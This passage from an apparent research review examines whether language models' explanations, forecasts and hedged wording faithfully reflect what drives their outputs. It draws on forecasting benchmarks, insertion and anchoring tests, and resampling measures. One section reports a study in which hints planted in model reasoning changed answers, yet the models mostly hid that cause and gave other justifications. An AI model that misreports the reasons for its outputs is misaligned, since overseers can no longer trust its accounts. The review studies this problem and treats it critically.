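On the same question, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, a system that reads many pages and writes a long report, gave 45%. Its report first gave a 30–40% chance of a large enough rise, assuming daily moves of about 1%, then discussed momentum and market worries before reaching the final figure. A normal distribution with those inputs gives about 23%, so the report contains an error, and no calculation supports the step from 30–40% to 45%. A reader can find this kind of mistake more easily in AuditForecast's output, where every number has its own line.

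The format also seems to help accuracy. With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, AuditForecast had a Brier score of 0.123 on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, compared with 0.134 for an agent that searched and reasoned freely. On Kalshi questions, the scores were 0.087 and 0.103. Cao and colleagues also tested letting the agent turn its factors into a final probability in prose instead of multiplying them. The score worsened from 0.076 to 0.082, but the test covered only 37 events, too few to establish the difference firmly.

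### Where the multipliers come from

It is easy to check that 0.308 × 0.85 × 0.78 × 1.12 is 0.229, but much harder to check the 0.78. As a likelihood ratio, it means that this pattern of failed attempts is 78% as probable before a close above $300 as before a close below it. The agent could in principle estimate that from past share prices, but its report gives only the recent prices and the judgment that they are a "moderate" reason to expect no. The agent still turns verbal judgments into numbers without showing how, although it now does so in several smaller steps.

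The base probability p₀ can also involve judgment, because the instructions let the agent estimate it qualitatively when no quantitative model fits the question. Share prices are a favorable case for such a model. On 369 questions about whether a value would cross a threshold, the base probability alone scored 0.098, and adding the factors improved the score only to 0.094.

Cao and colleagues audited the factors that the forecasting agent had listed for stock questions after the outcomes were known. A language model reconstructed what had happened between the forecast and the outcome, and judged that 73% of the factors pointed in the right direction and 66% were about the right size. The agent overstated the size of factors much more often than it understated it. It also left out some relevant factors. For example, news of a ceasefire with Iran drove a broad market rally and often appeared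 in the agent's search summaries, but the agent listed a related factor in only about half of the forecasts studied for that period.

This audit compares the factors with events in the world, so it can't show whether they describe the agent's reasons. An agent could read about the ceasefire, leave it off the list and still let it influence the other multipliers. It could also form a view of the final probability first, perhaps from a market price, and then choose multipliers to match. To get from 20% to 43% it needs multipliers whose product is 3, and 1.2 and 2.5 give the same result as 2 and 1.5.

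One possible test is to compare a multiplier with the model's other forecasts. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) checks whether probabilities for related questions are consistent. For example, a forecaster shouldn't give both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election. If an agent says a ceasefire doubles the odds of a rally, its odds when it knows of the ceasefire should be twice its odds when it doesn't. A multiplier that failed this test would be hard to defend as a description of how the agent uses the news.

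### Grading the reasons

Prophet Arena also grades rationales. To do this, Yang and colleagues asked the models for explicit reasoning and had Claude Sonnet 4 score it from 1 to 5 on five criteria: the choice of sources, the evidence extracted from them, how well the reasoning combines that evidence, how well it leads to the stated probability, and recognition of uncertainty. The table shows two of the criteria, the average of all five, and each model's Brier score in the main benchmark.

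| Model | Combining evidence | Reasoning leads to prediction | Average of five | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.14 | 3.97 | 3.88 | 0.184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.19 | 3.67 | 3.57 | 0.197 |
| Grok 4 | 3.33 | 3.48 | 3.48 | 0.189 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.93 | 3.39 | 3.41 | 0.194 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.29 | 2.37 | 2.68 | 0.219 |

The best and worst forecasters also have the best and worst reasoning scores. The rankings differ in between, where Gemini 2.5 Flash is second for how well its reasoning leads to its prediction but fourth for accuracy.

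Human graders scored 170 cases using the same instructions as the judge, without knowing which model had written the reasoning or how the judge had scored it. Their scores differed from the judge's by about 0.4 points on average, and more than 94% were within one point. This is somewhat reassuring, but a judge that gave nearly everything a 3 or a 4 could also stay close to the human graders if most of their scores were in the middle of the scale. The human graders, like the judge, saw only the text, so their agreement supports the judge's reading of the reasoning but is not evidence about what produced the forecast.

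### What rationales mention

Another approach is to count the kinds of evidence in rationales. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) had seven models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup, with and without web search. They labeled 1,456 rationales with a keyword list and a language model, and had people check 196 of them. With search, the share of rationales that mentioned recent form was 68 percentage points higher, betting odds or markets 60 points higher, and injuries or lineups 53 points higher. The share that made unsupported general claims was 18 points lower.

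Accuracy improved much less than the rationales changed. The Brier score, which in this study runs from 0 to 2 because a match has three possible results, fell from 0.535 to 0.512. The researchers observed searches in only 84.5% of the forecasts that allowed them.

Schröder and colleagues say that their labels do not establish which information causally influenced a forecast. For example, betting odds usually already reflect a striker's injury, so a model that follows the odds may mention the injury without adjusting its forecast for it. The label "injuries or lineups" would be correct because the rationale mentions the injury, but the injury would have affected the forecast only through the odds.

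A study of human forecasters shows that rationales can still be a sign of accuracy. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 55,463 forecasts with rationales from a geopolitical forecasting tournament held from 2011 to 2015. A language model scored each rationale on sixty features, such as use of statistics, extreme confidence, and agreement with the forecast. A combined score correlated with accuracy at 0.19 for single forecasts and 0.51 for forecasters over a season. It was better at identifying weak forecasters than the very best ones.

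Among forecasts whose rationales had been rated by people, the ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.07, compared with 0.23 for the combined score. The ratings correlated at 0.62 with the square root of the word count, although length had almost no relation to accuracy. Readers may well overrate a model's long rationales in the same way, and models can very easily write long ones.

### Agreement is weaker than faithfulness

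A grader can judge whether a rationale agrees with a forecast from the text and the number alone, but judging whether the rationale is faithful requires knowing what caused the number. In Prophet Arena, forecasts made with market prices alone were on average only slightly less accurate than forecasts made with prices and news. A model could therefore base its 79% for Real Madrid mostly on the market price, then justify it with the injury to Al Hilal's striker, giving a rationale that agrees with the forecast but omits its main cause.

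A prose explanation can also easily agree with the stated probability, because most arguments fit a range of numbers. GPT-4o's remarks about lineup problems and a new coach would suit 65% about as well as 70%. AuditForecast's format is stricter because its factors imply exactly one probability, but a model can still choose the multipliers to fit the number it states.

A faithful explanation can score badly for agreement with the stated probability. Suppose a model writes that it followed the market price although the news it found pointed the other way. If it did, the explanation is faithful, but a grader looking for evidence that supports the probability would probably mark it down.

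A clear mismatch between a rationale and its forecast is more informative than a match. If the rationale supports 30% and the forecast is 80%, the stated reasons can't be the whole explanation. When the two agree, a researcher has to change the evidence and see whether the forecast changes. One group did this by removing and faking the evidence given to a forecasting model.

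## Inserting words and numbers to see whether the explanation mentions them

Researchers can change the evidence they give a model by as much as whole news articles or as little as one word. Single words make it easy to test faithfulness automatically, because a program can insert many of them and check whether the explanations mention the ones that changed the output.

*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) includes such a test for explanations of uncertainty. The paper's system, CLUE, has a language model judge a claim against two or three passages of evidence and then explain in prose why it is unsure. An explanation such as "the two trials disagree about the dose" gives a fact-checker something to look up, whereas "73% confident" is of little use.

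### How CLUE produces an explanation

CLUE starts from the probabilities the model gives to three verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or does neither. It computes their entropy, u, in the same way as semantic entropy, but over verdicts instead of groups of answers. Verdict probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% give an entropy of 0.90, and three equally likely verdicts give the maximum, 1.10.

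CLUE then looks for the phrases behind the uncertainty. It picks the attention head in the model's last layer that matters most to the verdict. An attention head passes information between positions in the text, and its weights show how strongly it links each word to every other word. CLUE uses these weights to find clusters of strongly linked words between the claim and each passage, and between the passages themselves. This gives a list of phrase pairs with importance scores. GPT-4o labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.

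Finally, the model receives the three highest-scoring pairs with their labels, gives a verdict and explains how the pairs affect its confidence. Another version of CLUE also steers the model's attention toward the phrases in these pairs while it writes. In the 100 attention heads that affect the entropy most, it multiplies the weight on all words outside these phrases by 0.01, then rescales the weights.

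CLUE estimates the sources of the model's uncertainty and puts them in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to discover them itself. For comparison, Sun and colleagues used a plain prompt that asks the model to find the most influential pairs. This is closer to what happens when users ask a chatbot why it is unsure.

### The insertion test

To test an explanation, Sun and colleagues pick four nouns or verbs at random in the claim and evidence. Before each one they insert a random adjective or adverb, trying three different words at each place, so every claim yields twelve altered versions. For each version they record how far the entropy moved, Δu = |u(original) − u(altered)|, and whether the model's explanation contains the inserted word. Then they correlate the two:

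r = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(n₁n₀ / n²)

M₁ is the average Δu for words that the explanations mention, and M₀ is the average for words they don't. n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of words in those two groups, n is the total, and s is the standard deviation of Δu over all the insertions.

Suppose four inserted words change the entropy by 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0. If the explanations mention the 0.4 word and one of the 0.2 words, the average change is 0.3 for the mentioned words and 0.1 for the others. The standard deviation of the four changes is 0.141, so r = 0.2 / 0.141 × √(4/16), or about 0.71. If they mention the 0.4 word and the word with no effect, both averages are 0.2 and r is zero. If they mention one 0.2 word and the word with no effect, r is about −0.71.

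The main experiments used three open models from 2024 and two sets of 600 claims: HealthVer, which covers health, and DRUID, which is closer to everyday fact-checking.

| Model and dataset | Plain prompt | Phrase pairs supplied | Pairs and steered attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, HealthVer | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| OLMo-2-13B, HealthVer | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Gemma-2-9B, HealthVer | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
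| Qwen2.5-14B, DRUID | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| OLMo-2-13B, DRUID | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| Gemma-2-9B, DRUID | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

With the plain prompt, the explanations were slightly more likely to mention words that made little difference than words that mattered. One possible reason is that a random adjective can be odd enough to attract comment without affecting the verdict, but the experiment doesn't test this. Some of the plain prompt's scores were positive. It scored 0.08 when Sun and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-14B a third passage on HealthVer, and 0.12 with two passages and a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Supplying pairs and steering attention raised these scores to 0.13 and 0.18.

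### What the entropy test can miss

All of these correlations are small. A correlation of 0.10 accounts for about 1% of the variation in entropy changes. It is statistically significant because each setting has 7,200 insertions and the test treats them as independent, although every claim contributes twelve. Sun and colleagues estimate that each 0.01 of correlation adds about one percentage point to the chance that an explanation names an influential word, but this holds only if explanations mention about half of the inserted words. If they mention one in twenty, a correlation of 0.10 adds roughly four points rather than ten.

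Searching for the exact inserted word is a crude way to test whether an explanation acknowledges it. The test misses paraphrases, such as an explanation that describes the claim as hedged when the inserted word is "allegedly". It also counts a quoted phrase that contains the word as a mention, even if nothing in the explanation indicates that the word mattered. The phrases CLUE supplies can include the inserted word, so some of the improvement could come from copying.

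Entropy also doesn't depend on which verdict is most probable. Suppose an inserted word changes the probabilities of "supports" and "refutes" from 70% and 20% to 20% and 70%. The verdict has reversed, but the entropy is the same, so the test registers no effect. The earlier test that Sun and colleagues adapted measures the shift in the probabilities themselves, so it would register a large change.

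More importantly, the models in this test never stated a probability, and the words that change the entropy may differ from those that would change a stated probability.

Readers' preferences also give little evidence that CLUE's explanations are better. Twelve participants ranked sets of three explanations, one from the plain prompt and one from each of CLUE's two versions. A CLUE explanation came first for overall quality 68% of the time, but random ranking would give about 67%. The figures were slightly higher for helpfulness (73%) and lack of redundancy (76%).

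*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* criticizes random insertions for producing text unlike anything a model would normally read. *Walk the Talk?* avoids this by having a language model remove or change a whole concept, such as a patient's vital signs, and rewrite the question so it still reads naturally. On 30 medical exam questions, the correlation between a concept's effect on the answers and how often explanations cited it was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with wide margins of error. These correlations are higher than CLUE's, but the two methods differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. One question described a teenager who collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, but its explanations never mentioned it and always mentioned her vital signs, which had less than a quarter of the effect.

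### Irrelevant numbers

People's estimates tend to move toward a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Psychologists call this *anchoring*, and the number an anchor. Language models do it too. An anchor is better than a random adjective for testing explanations because it should push the answer in a known direction and a careful forecaster would give it no weight.

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, told models that a slot machine had stopped on 114, then asked for the weight of a pelican in kilograms. They asked 40 questions of this kind, each 100 times with the irrelevant number, or anchor, and 100 times without it. They counted a question as anchored if the difference was statistically significant and the answers differed by more than 20% on average. By this standard, the anchors affected 67.5% of questions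 for Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, 15% for DeepSeek-R1, 12.8% for GPT-4o and 5% for Qwen3-235B in thinking mode. The 20% threshold counts differences in either direction, so models with erratic answers meet it more easily.

Anchors related to the question had more effect on the larger models. The researchers first asked a question such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, then asked for the number. Even DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B showed anchoring on about a third of questions. But a model could reasonably use the first question as a hint, so these cases are less clearly errors.

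In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) measured the shift with a tighter control. They gave models a question with nine possible answers, preceded by a sentence about a slot machine that contained a number, the anchor. The control prompt had a string of X's in place of the number. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, low anchors lowered the expected answer by 14% of the range of options, and high anchors raised it by 20%. On a question with a correct answer of 27 days and anchors of 15 and 49, a 20% shift would be about seven days. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the shifts were only 6% and 2%.

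Owusu and colleagues also located connections inside the models that carry the anchor's influence. They ran the control prompt, kept its values in a chosen set of connections, and replaced all other values with those from the anchored run. Keeping the control values in a small set of connections restored most of the preference for the correct option over the anchor. High and low anchors acted through nearly the same layers. The anchor's effect on the computation is therefore well established in these models, but they replied with only a letter, so there was no explanation to check against that effect.

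### Whether more thinking removes the anchor

Huang and colleagues found that the two reasoning models had the lowest overall rates of anchoring. Reasoning may not be the cause, because these models also differ from the others in size and training. Asking ordinary models to set out a standard before answering gave mixed results. It halved Llama-3.1-8B's rate on questions like the one about fjords, from 38% to 19%. On slot-machine questions, the rate rose from 29% to 33% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 35% to 50% for Qwen2.5-7B.

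*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) compared reasoning models with closely related models, or with the same model with thinking turned off. In October 2026, Kraishan reported results for seven models, which responded to business scenarios by choosing a point on a scale. Anchors shifted the answers by an average of 0.163 of the scale, or about one and a half steps on an eleven-point scale, and the shift was positive in every model.

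More thinking did not reliably reduce bias. The clearest evidence comes from Claude Haiku 4.5, because Kraishan could vary its thinking from zero to several hundred tokens without changing the model. The overall size of its biases stayed about the same. The other models gave weaker evidence because GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every limit above zero, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often ignored the limit. No condition averaged more than about 3,400 tokens, so much longer reasoning might still help.

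Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This reduced anchoring on all five anchoring questions, but by an average of only 0.015, or about a tenth of the effect (p = .057). With so few questions, the reduction may be due to chance. Even if it is real, a model can write down the anchor and still be influenced by it, so a mention of the number is poor evidence that the model has discounted it.

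Much less is known about whether explanations mention an anchor's influence. Huang and colleagues used a language model to find mentions of the anchor in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, and found more of them on questions with anchoring than on questions without it. Faithful traces would be expected to show this pattern, but a trace can also mention 2,500 fjords simply because the user asked about 2,500 fjords. Mentioning the number is different from stating that it raised the estimate. None of these studies asked a model, after an anchored answer, what had moved its estimate.

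### Hints planted in the reasoning

For *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (March 2026), Hao, Chen and colleagues chose 50 requests for top-five lists, each with one item that models nearly always include, such as Einstein among the greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then planted a sentence in the model's private reasoning, written as if the model had thought of it, that gave a reason to leave that item out. Extreme hints gave a hostile reason, such as hatred of humans. Plausible hints gave a mild one, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Afterward, the researchers asked the model why it had left the item out.

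| Model | Item still listed, extreme hint | Item still listed, plausible hint | Hint disclosed, extreme | Hint disclosed, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Without hints, the models listed the item more than 99% of the time. The hints therefore changed their answers, but the models seldom said so. In one reply, the model instead explained that Einstein would have overshadowed other scientists who also deserved a mention.

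The disclosure rates are probably somewhat too low. Hao and colleagues counted a disclosure only if the reply restated the planted reason and presented it as the model's own. The rates also cover all 30,000 samples with hints, including those where the model kept the item on the list and so had no omission to explain. DeepSeek-R1 followed plausible hints in only 56% of cases, so its disclosure rate among those cases could be as high as 63%. The same correction raises its rate for extreme hints only slightly, to 7% at most.

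Qwen3-235B disclosed 71% of plausible hints and 18% of extreme ones, although both were in the same part of its reasoning. This large gap suggests that the models were not simply unable to identify the cause. One disclosure even described an irrational instruction in the reasoning that the user couldn't see. A more likely explanation is that training discourages models from repeating hateful text or attributing it to themselves. Hao and colleagues found that activations in Qwen3-8B aligned with a direction associated with flattery while it wrote its false explanations. However, this is weak evidence of an intention to deceive, because they compared that direction with directions for other traits, not with the activations behind honest replies.

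The hint's location also matters. In a small case study, a model treated a hint to leave an item out as its own decision only when the hint was in its reasoning. When the same hint was in the user's message, the model said that the user wanted the item left out. An anchor in a forecasting prompt is more like a hint in the user's message, so a model might be more likely to acknowledge it. But unlike a slot-machine number, the hints in the study were explicit instructions to omit something.

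### Explanations that help predict answers

A month earlier, in February 2026, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* had reported a more encouraging result. The researchers gave 18 models short descriptions of people and asked for a yes-or-no judgment with an explanation, such as whether a patient has heart disease. A second model then had to predict the first model's answer for a similar person, who differed in one or two features. It made the prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

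gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised the accuracy of the predictions from 72.5% to 82.05%. The gain is 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, or about 35%. Across the 18 models, this share ranged from 11% to 37%.

Some explanations did much worse than average, and between 5% and 15% led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were swapped. The gain was only 6% on such dilemmas, compared with 43% on diagnosing diabetes.

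In the researchers' initial experiments, explanations helped more when the model had stated higher confidence. If this holds up, explanations help least when stated confidence is low, which is when a reader needs them most. This may be partly because an unsure model can give either answer to the same question, so a reader can't predict from a list of reasons which one it will give. A fully faithful explanation would mention that the model could have given either answer, but the researchers never saw one that did.

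These results are compatible with the ones on planted hints because the two experiments vary different things. The predictors dealt with changes in age, chest pain or level of education, which people ordinarily mention when they explain such judgments. The planted hints involved a slot machine, which hardly anyone would think to mention, and a hatred of humans, which few would admit to. A model that explains its answers as people usually do will name many of the ordinary causes and omit the strange or embarrassing ones.

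A model's own explanations help only slightly more than other models' explanations, which supports this reading. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with those of unrelated models, so explanations from models with no access to the one being explained provided most of the benefit. General knowledge of what matters in heart disease helps a lot in predicting a model that has the same knowledge.

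As with the earlier election forecasts copied from betting odds, the result depends on which similar questions the tester chooses. To detect an anchor's influence, the tester would have to include some pairs of questions that differ only in the stray number.

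## Whether a model can describe the range of answers it might give

A model that states 75% confidence in an answer leaves 25% for other answers, and a good explanation of the number would also describe them. That description is easier to check than a list of reasons, because a researcher can ask the model the same question many times and see which answers come up.

*SelfReflect* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2026), a study carried out mostly at Apple, turned this idea into a test. Its opening example is the question "What is the main city of France?" Most of the model's sampled answers are Paris, but one is Marseille and one is Toulouse. The summary "Paris, 75%" leaves out the other two cities. A full summary would give Paris 75%, mention that it is the capital and a commercial hub, and add Toulouse and Marseille as possibilities. The summary has to describe the model's answers, whether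 or not they are true, so it would not add that Orléans was once the capital, which none of the sampled answers mention.

### Scoring a summary with missing words

The criterion is that a summary S should help someone predict a fresh answer B exactly as well as the sampled answers A₁ … Aₙ do:

p(B | S) = p(B | A₁, …, Aₙ)

Whole answers are hard to predict, so Kirchhof and colleagues hide one word of an answer at a time. A second language model, the judge, guesses the hidden word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading 50 sampled answers. Kirchhof and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, if the two predictions agree for every hidden word, then predictions of whole answers from the summary and from the samples also agree.

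One example question asks who Australia's first prime minister was. The summary gives Edmund Barton 70% and lists Andrew Fisher and "Edmund Deakin" as other possibilities. (Deakin's first name was Alfred, but the test is about what the model might answer.) The judge then predicts the hidden surname after "Edmund" in a fresh answer. It gives Barton 70% and Deakin 28% when it has the summary, and 78% and 18% when it has the samples. The score is the share of probability that would have to move between words to make the two predictions equal, about 0.10 here, and lower scores are better. The researchers flatten the judge's probabilities somewhat before comparing them, then average the scores over the words of 50 fresh answers and over 1,000 questions per dataset.

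The French example shows which summaries do well. Suppose that in eight tries the model answers Paris six times and Marseille and Toulouse once each, and that the judge relies only on the summary.

| Summary | Judge's prediction | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 75% Paris, otherwise Marseille or Toulouse | 75% Paris, 12.5% each for the others | 0 |
| Paris | 100% Paris | 0.25 |
| 60% Paris, otherwise Lyon or Nice | 60% Paris, 20% each for Lyon and Nice | 0.40 |
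| Paris, Marseille or Toulouse | 33% each | 0.42 |

Giving only the most common answer is therefore hard to improve on. A summary does better only if it includes the right alternatives in roughly the right proportions. A list of the wrong cities does worse, even if it looks thoughtful.

To validate the score, Kirchhof and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash write good summaries of sampled answers, and bad ones in the same style with key facts changed. The good summary got the better score in 98.8% of pairs. It also did so in 93.2% of pairs where the weaker summary was accurate but left out some possibilities and details. A language model asked to grade the summaries directly favored the good one in 98.3% of the first kind of pair but 47.3% of the second, about what guessing would give. The score also agreed with the majority preference of five human raters nearly as well as individual raters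 agreed with each other (0.69 and 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement).

### Asking directly and supplying samples

The researchers then tested 20 models, four of them reasoning models, on factual questions. They asked each model to summarize the answers it might give, first directly and then after showing it 10 or 20 of its own sampled answers. The table gives scores in thousandths for six of the models.

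| Model | Most likely answer only | Direct request | Direct request, with reasoning | After reading 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning model) | 96 | – | 105 | 90 |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning model) | 103 | – | 104 | 89 |

Asking a model directly to describe its range of answers never improved the score by more than two thousandths over giving a single answer, and usually made it worse. Letting the model read 20 samples improved the score by 4 to 14 thousandths in every model except the smallest, whose score did not change. These differences look small partly because many questions leave no room for improvement. Qwen2.5 72B gave the same answer every time to half of the questions, so a single answer was already the best summary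 for those. On one set of questions, people who summarized this model's samples scored 90 and the model scored 88, so the models can evidently write a good summary when they have the samples to read.

The summaries models write without samples are less closely related to their answers. For Qwen2.5 72B, Kirchhof and colleagues classified the sampled answers and the reasoned summaries by whether they contained one possibility or several. The summary listed several possibilities about 67% of the time when the samples all agreed, compared with about 85% when the samples differed. They call the two nearly independent, although these figures show a weak relation. The prompt may partly explain the result, since a model asked for all the possible answers could reasonably list what might be true instead of what it would itself reply. The extra possibilities also have some value, since the reasoned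 summaries included the correct answer 74% of the time, compared with 71% for the single answer.

As with other explanations, a model can use general knowledge to name plausible alternatives to Paris, but not to work out how often it would itself answer Toulouse. Where general knowledge is enough, describing a distribution can work better than sampling from it. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared human data with models' predictions of how populations respond. Most general-purpose models came closer to the human data when they wrote out the whole distribution than when researchers prompted them repeatedly for individual responses and counted the results.

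Supplying the samples solves the practical problem but requires extra computation. It is not evidence of self-knowledge, because the samples are then ordinary text that another model could also summarize. Kirchhof and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on 10,000 good summaries, but this helped only on the questions it had trained on.

### Hedges and the answers behind them

Most replies contain neither percentages nor lists of alternatives, only wording such as "I think" or "probably". *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* introduced a way to compare that wording with sampled answers in 2024. For each assertion,

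faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

Decisiveness is a judge model's estimate of how probable a reader would think the assertion is, based only on its wording. Confidence is the share of 20 resampled answers that don't contradict the assertion. Suppose a model states flatly that someone was born in 1961, and 8 of the 20 answers give another year. Confidence is 0.6 and decisiveness is close to 1, so faithfulness is about 0.6. If the model had used a hedge that readers took to mean 60%, faithfulness would be 1.

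A model whose answers rarely vary could always be decisive and still get a high average on these scores. The paper therefore uses a measure called cMFG (conditional mean faithful generation), which gives equal weight to every level of confidence from 0 to 1. A model that is always decisive scores 0.5. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three Gemini models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 without an instruction to hedge. With such an instruction, the best scores were 0.70 for Gemini Ultra and 0.63 for GPT-4, and the hedges were only weakly related to confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports a similar range for state-of-the-art models, typically 0.5 to 0.7.

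These numbers are easy to misread because an uninformative strategy can score above 0.5. If a model worded every assertion as having a 50% chance of being true, its decisiveness would always be 0.5. The average distance between 0.5 and a number spread evenly from 0 to 1 is 0.25, so the model would score 0.75, better than Gemini Ultra, without distinguishing one answer from another. A rise in cMFG may therefore mean only that a model hedges more, so it helps to look at correlations as well.

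*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) applied the measure to 16 models and 10 datasets. Average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without an instruction to express uncertainty, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of four simple instructions for each dataset. No single wording was best for every model. For 15 of the 16 models, the rank correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence across datasets was between −0.22 and 0.40.

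Methods for making confidence more accurate did not make hedging more faithful. One of them, a prompt that has the model first recall relevant facts and reflect on them, lowered cMFG from between 0.51 and 0.62 to between 0.17 and 0.29. Liu and colleagues improved faithfulness by up to 61% with system prompts that told models to reflect on their own confidence and express it in their answers. Human judges preferred these answers to those from a simple request for uncertainty 83% of the time. The 61% alone doesn't establish that the models hedged in the right places, because constant hedging can also raise the score. Others have fine-tuned models on hedges matched to how much their sampled answers agree, as in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025).

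### Long reasoning traces

Resampling works well for a short answer such as a birth year, but not for a long reasoning trace, because a second attempt may take a different route and have no step that corresponds to the one being checked. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, therefore keep the trace up to a given step and sample ten continuations from there. They measure confidence in that step as the share of continuations consistent with it, then compare that share with how decisively the step is worded. They do this for at most 20 steps per trace.

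Sampling continuations from a given step measures the model's confidence given everything already written. If the model misreads the problem in step 2, all ten continuations from step 3 may agree because they start from the same mistake. The method would then record high confidence in step 3 even if fresh attempts at the problem would have gone differently.

Gani and colleagues also used two estimates that need no resampling. One measures how concentrated the token probabilities are, and the other combines token probabilities with the model's activations throughout the trace. These two estimates and resampling often disagreed about the same text, so whether a model counts as faithful can depend on which one the researcher uses. Across traces, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the token-based estimate but only 0.10 with resampling. In earlier work on ordinary models, Liu and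 colleagues chose resampling partly because other estimates matched decisiveness poorly in preliminary tests.

The results also depend on the scale. The token-based estimate has no natural upper limit, so Gani and colleagues divide it by 8 and cap the result at 1. A raw value of 6 becomes 0.75, but dividing by 10 would make it 0.60, which would change its gap from decisiveness even though the model was the same. Their faithfulness scores are mostly between 0.64 and 0.79 in the main comparison. These scores can't be judged against the old baseline of 0.5, because they cover only the range of confidence that each model uses. If that range runs from 0.6 to 0.9, a model that is always decisive scores about 0.75.

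Comparisons between related models avoid some of these problems. Gani and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version fine-tuned on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. On graduate-level science questions, decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46 and faithfulness from 0.82 to 0.53, while activation-based confidence rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89. A Qwen model changed in the same way. The fine-tuned models wrote more hesitation and self-correction without a matching drop in internal confidence. They may have learned this style from their training text, which was full of such phrases. Telling reasoning models to express uncertainty, including with one of the prompts that had worked on ordinary models, barely changed their average faithfulness, although their accuracy improved.

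### When every sample repeats the same error

All resampling tests treat disagreement among answers as the model's uncertainty, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness* raised this objection in 2023. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave ten identical independent answers for about 12% of its hallucinations on a reading-comprehension dataset. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), more than 68% of one group of errors by instruction-tuned models persisted across ten resamplings.

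*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that the model repeats, in meaning, in all of 15 further samples. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made far fewer of the other errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Semantic entropy measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, so it predictably failed to separate self-consistent errors from correct answers, with an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for the other errors.

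Probes on the models' activations reached 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors when trained and tested on the same dataset, and 0.69 to 0.79 when tested on a different dataset. The activations therefore carry some information about these errors that the sampled answers don't, although the probes may only be detecting difficult kinds of question. Other models can also help detect these errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors.

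Reasoning seems to make the remaining errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models on five benchmarks with reasoning on and off, keeping the weights the same. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the 32-billion-parameter model on a set of mathematics problems, the probability of a match rose from 0.30 to 0.49. Reasoning also made errors rarer, so an answer the samples agree on isn't necessarily less trustworthy in a reasoning model. But when such a model is wrong, its samples are less likely to disagree, which makes the error harder to detect.

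Sampling is also a weak standard because the spread of answers depends on the temperature setting. If the model in the French example chooses the city with a single token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which raises Paris from 75% to about 95%. A summary that was right at the first setting is wrong at the second, although the model's weights and the question are the same.

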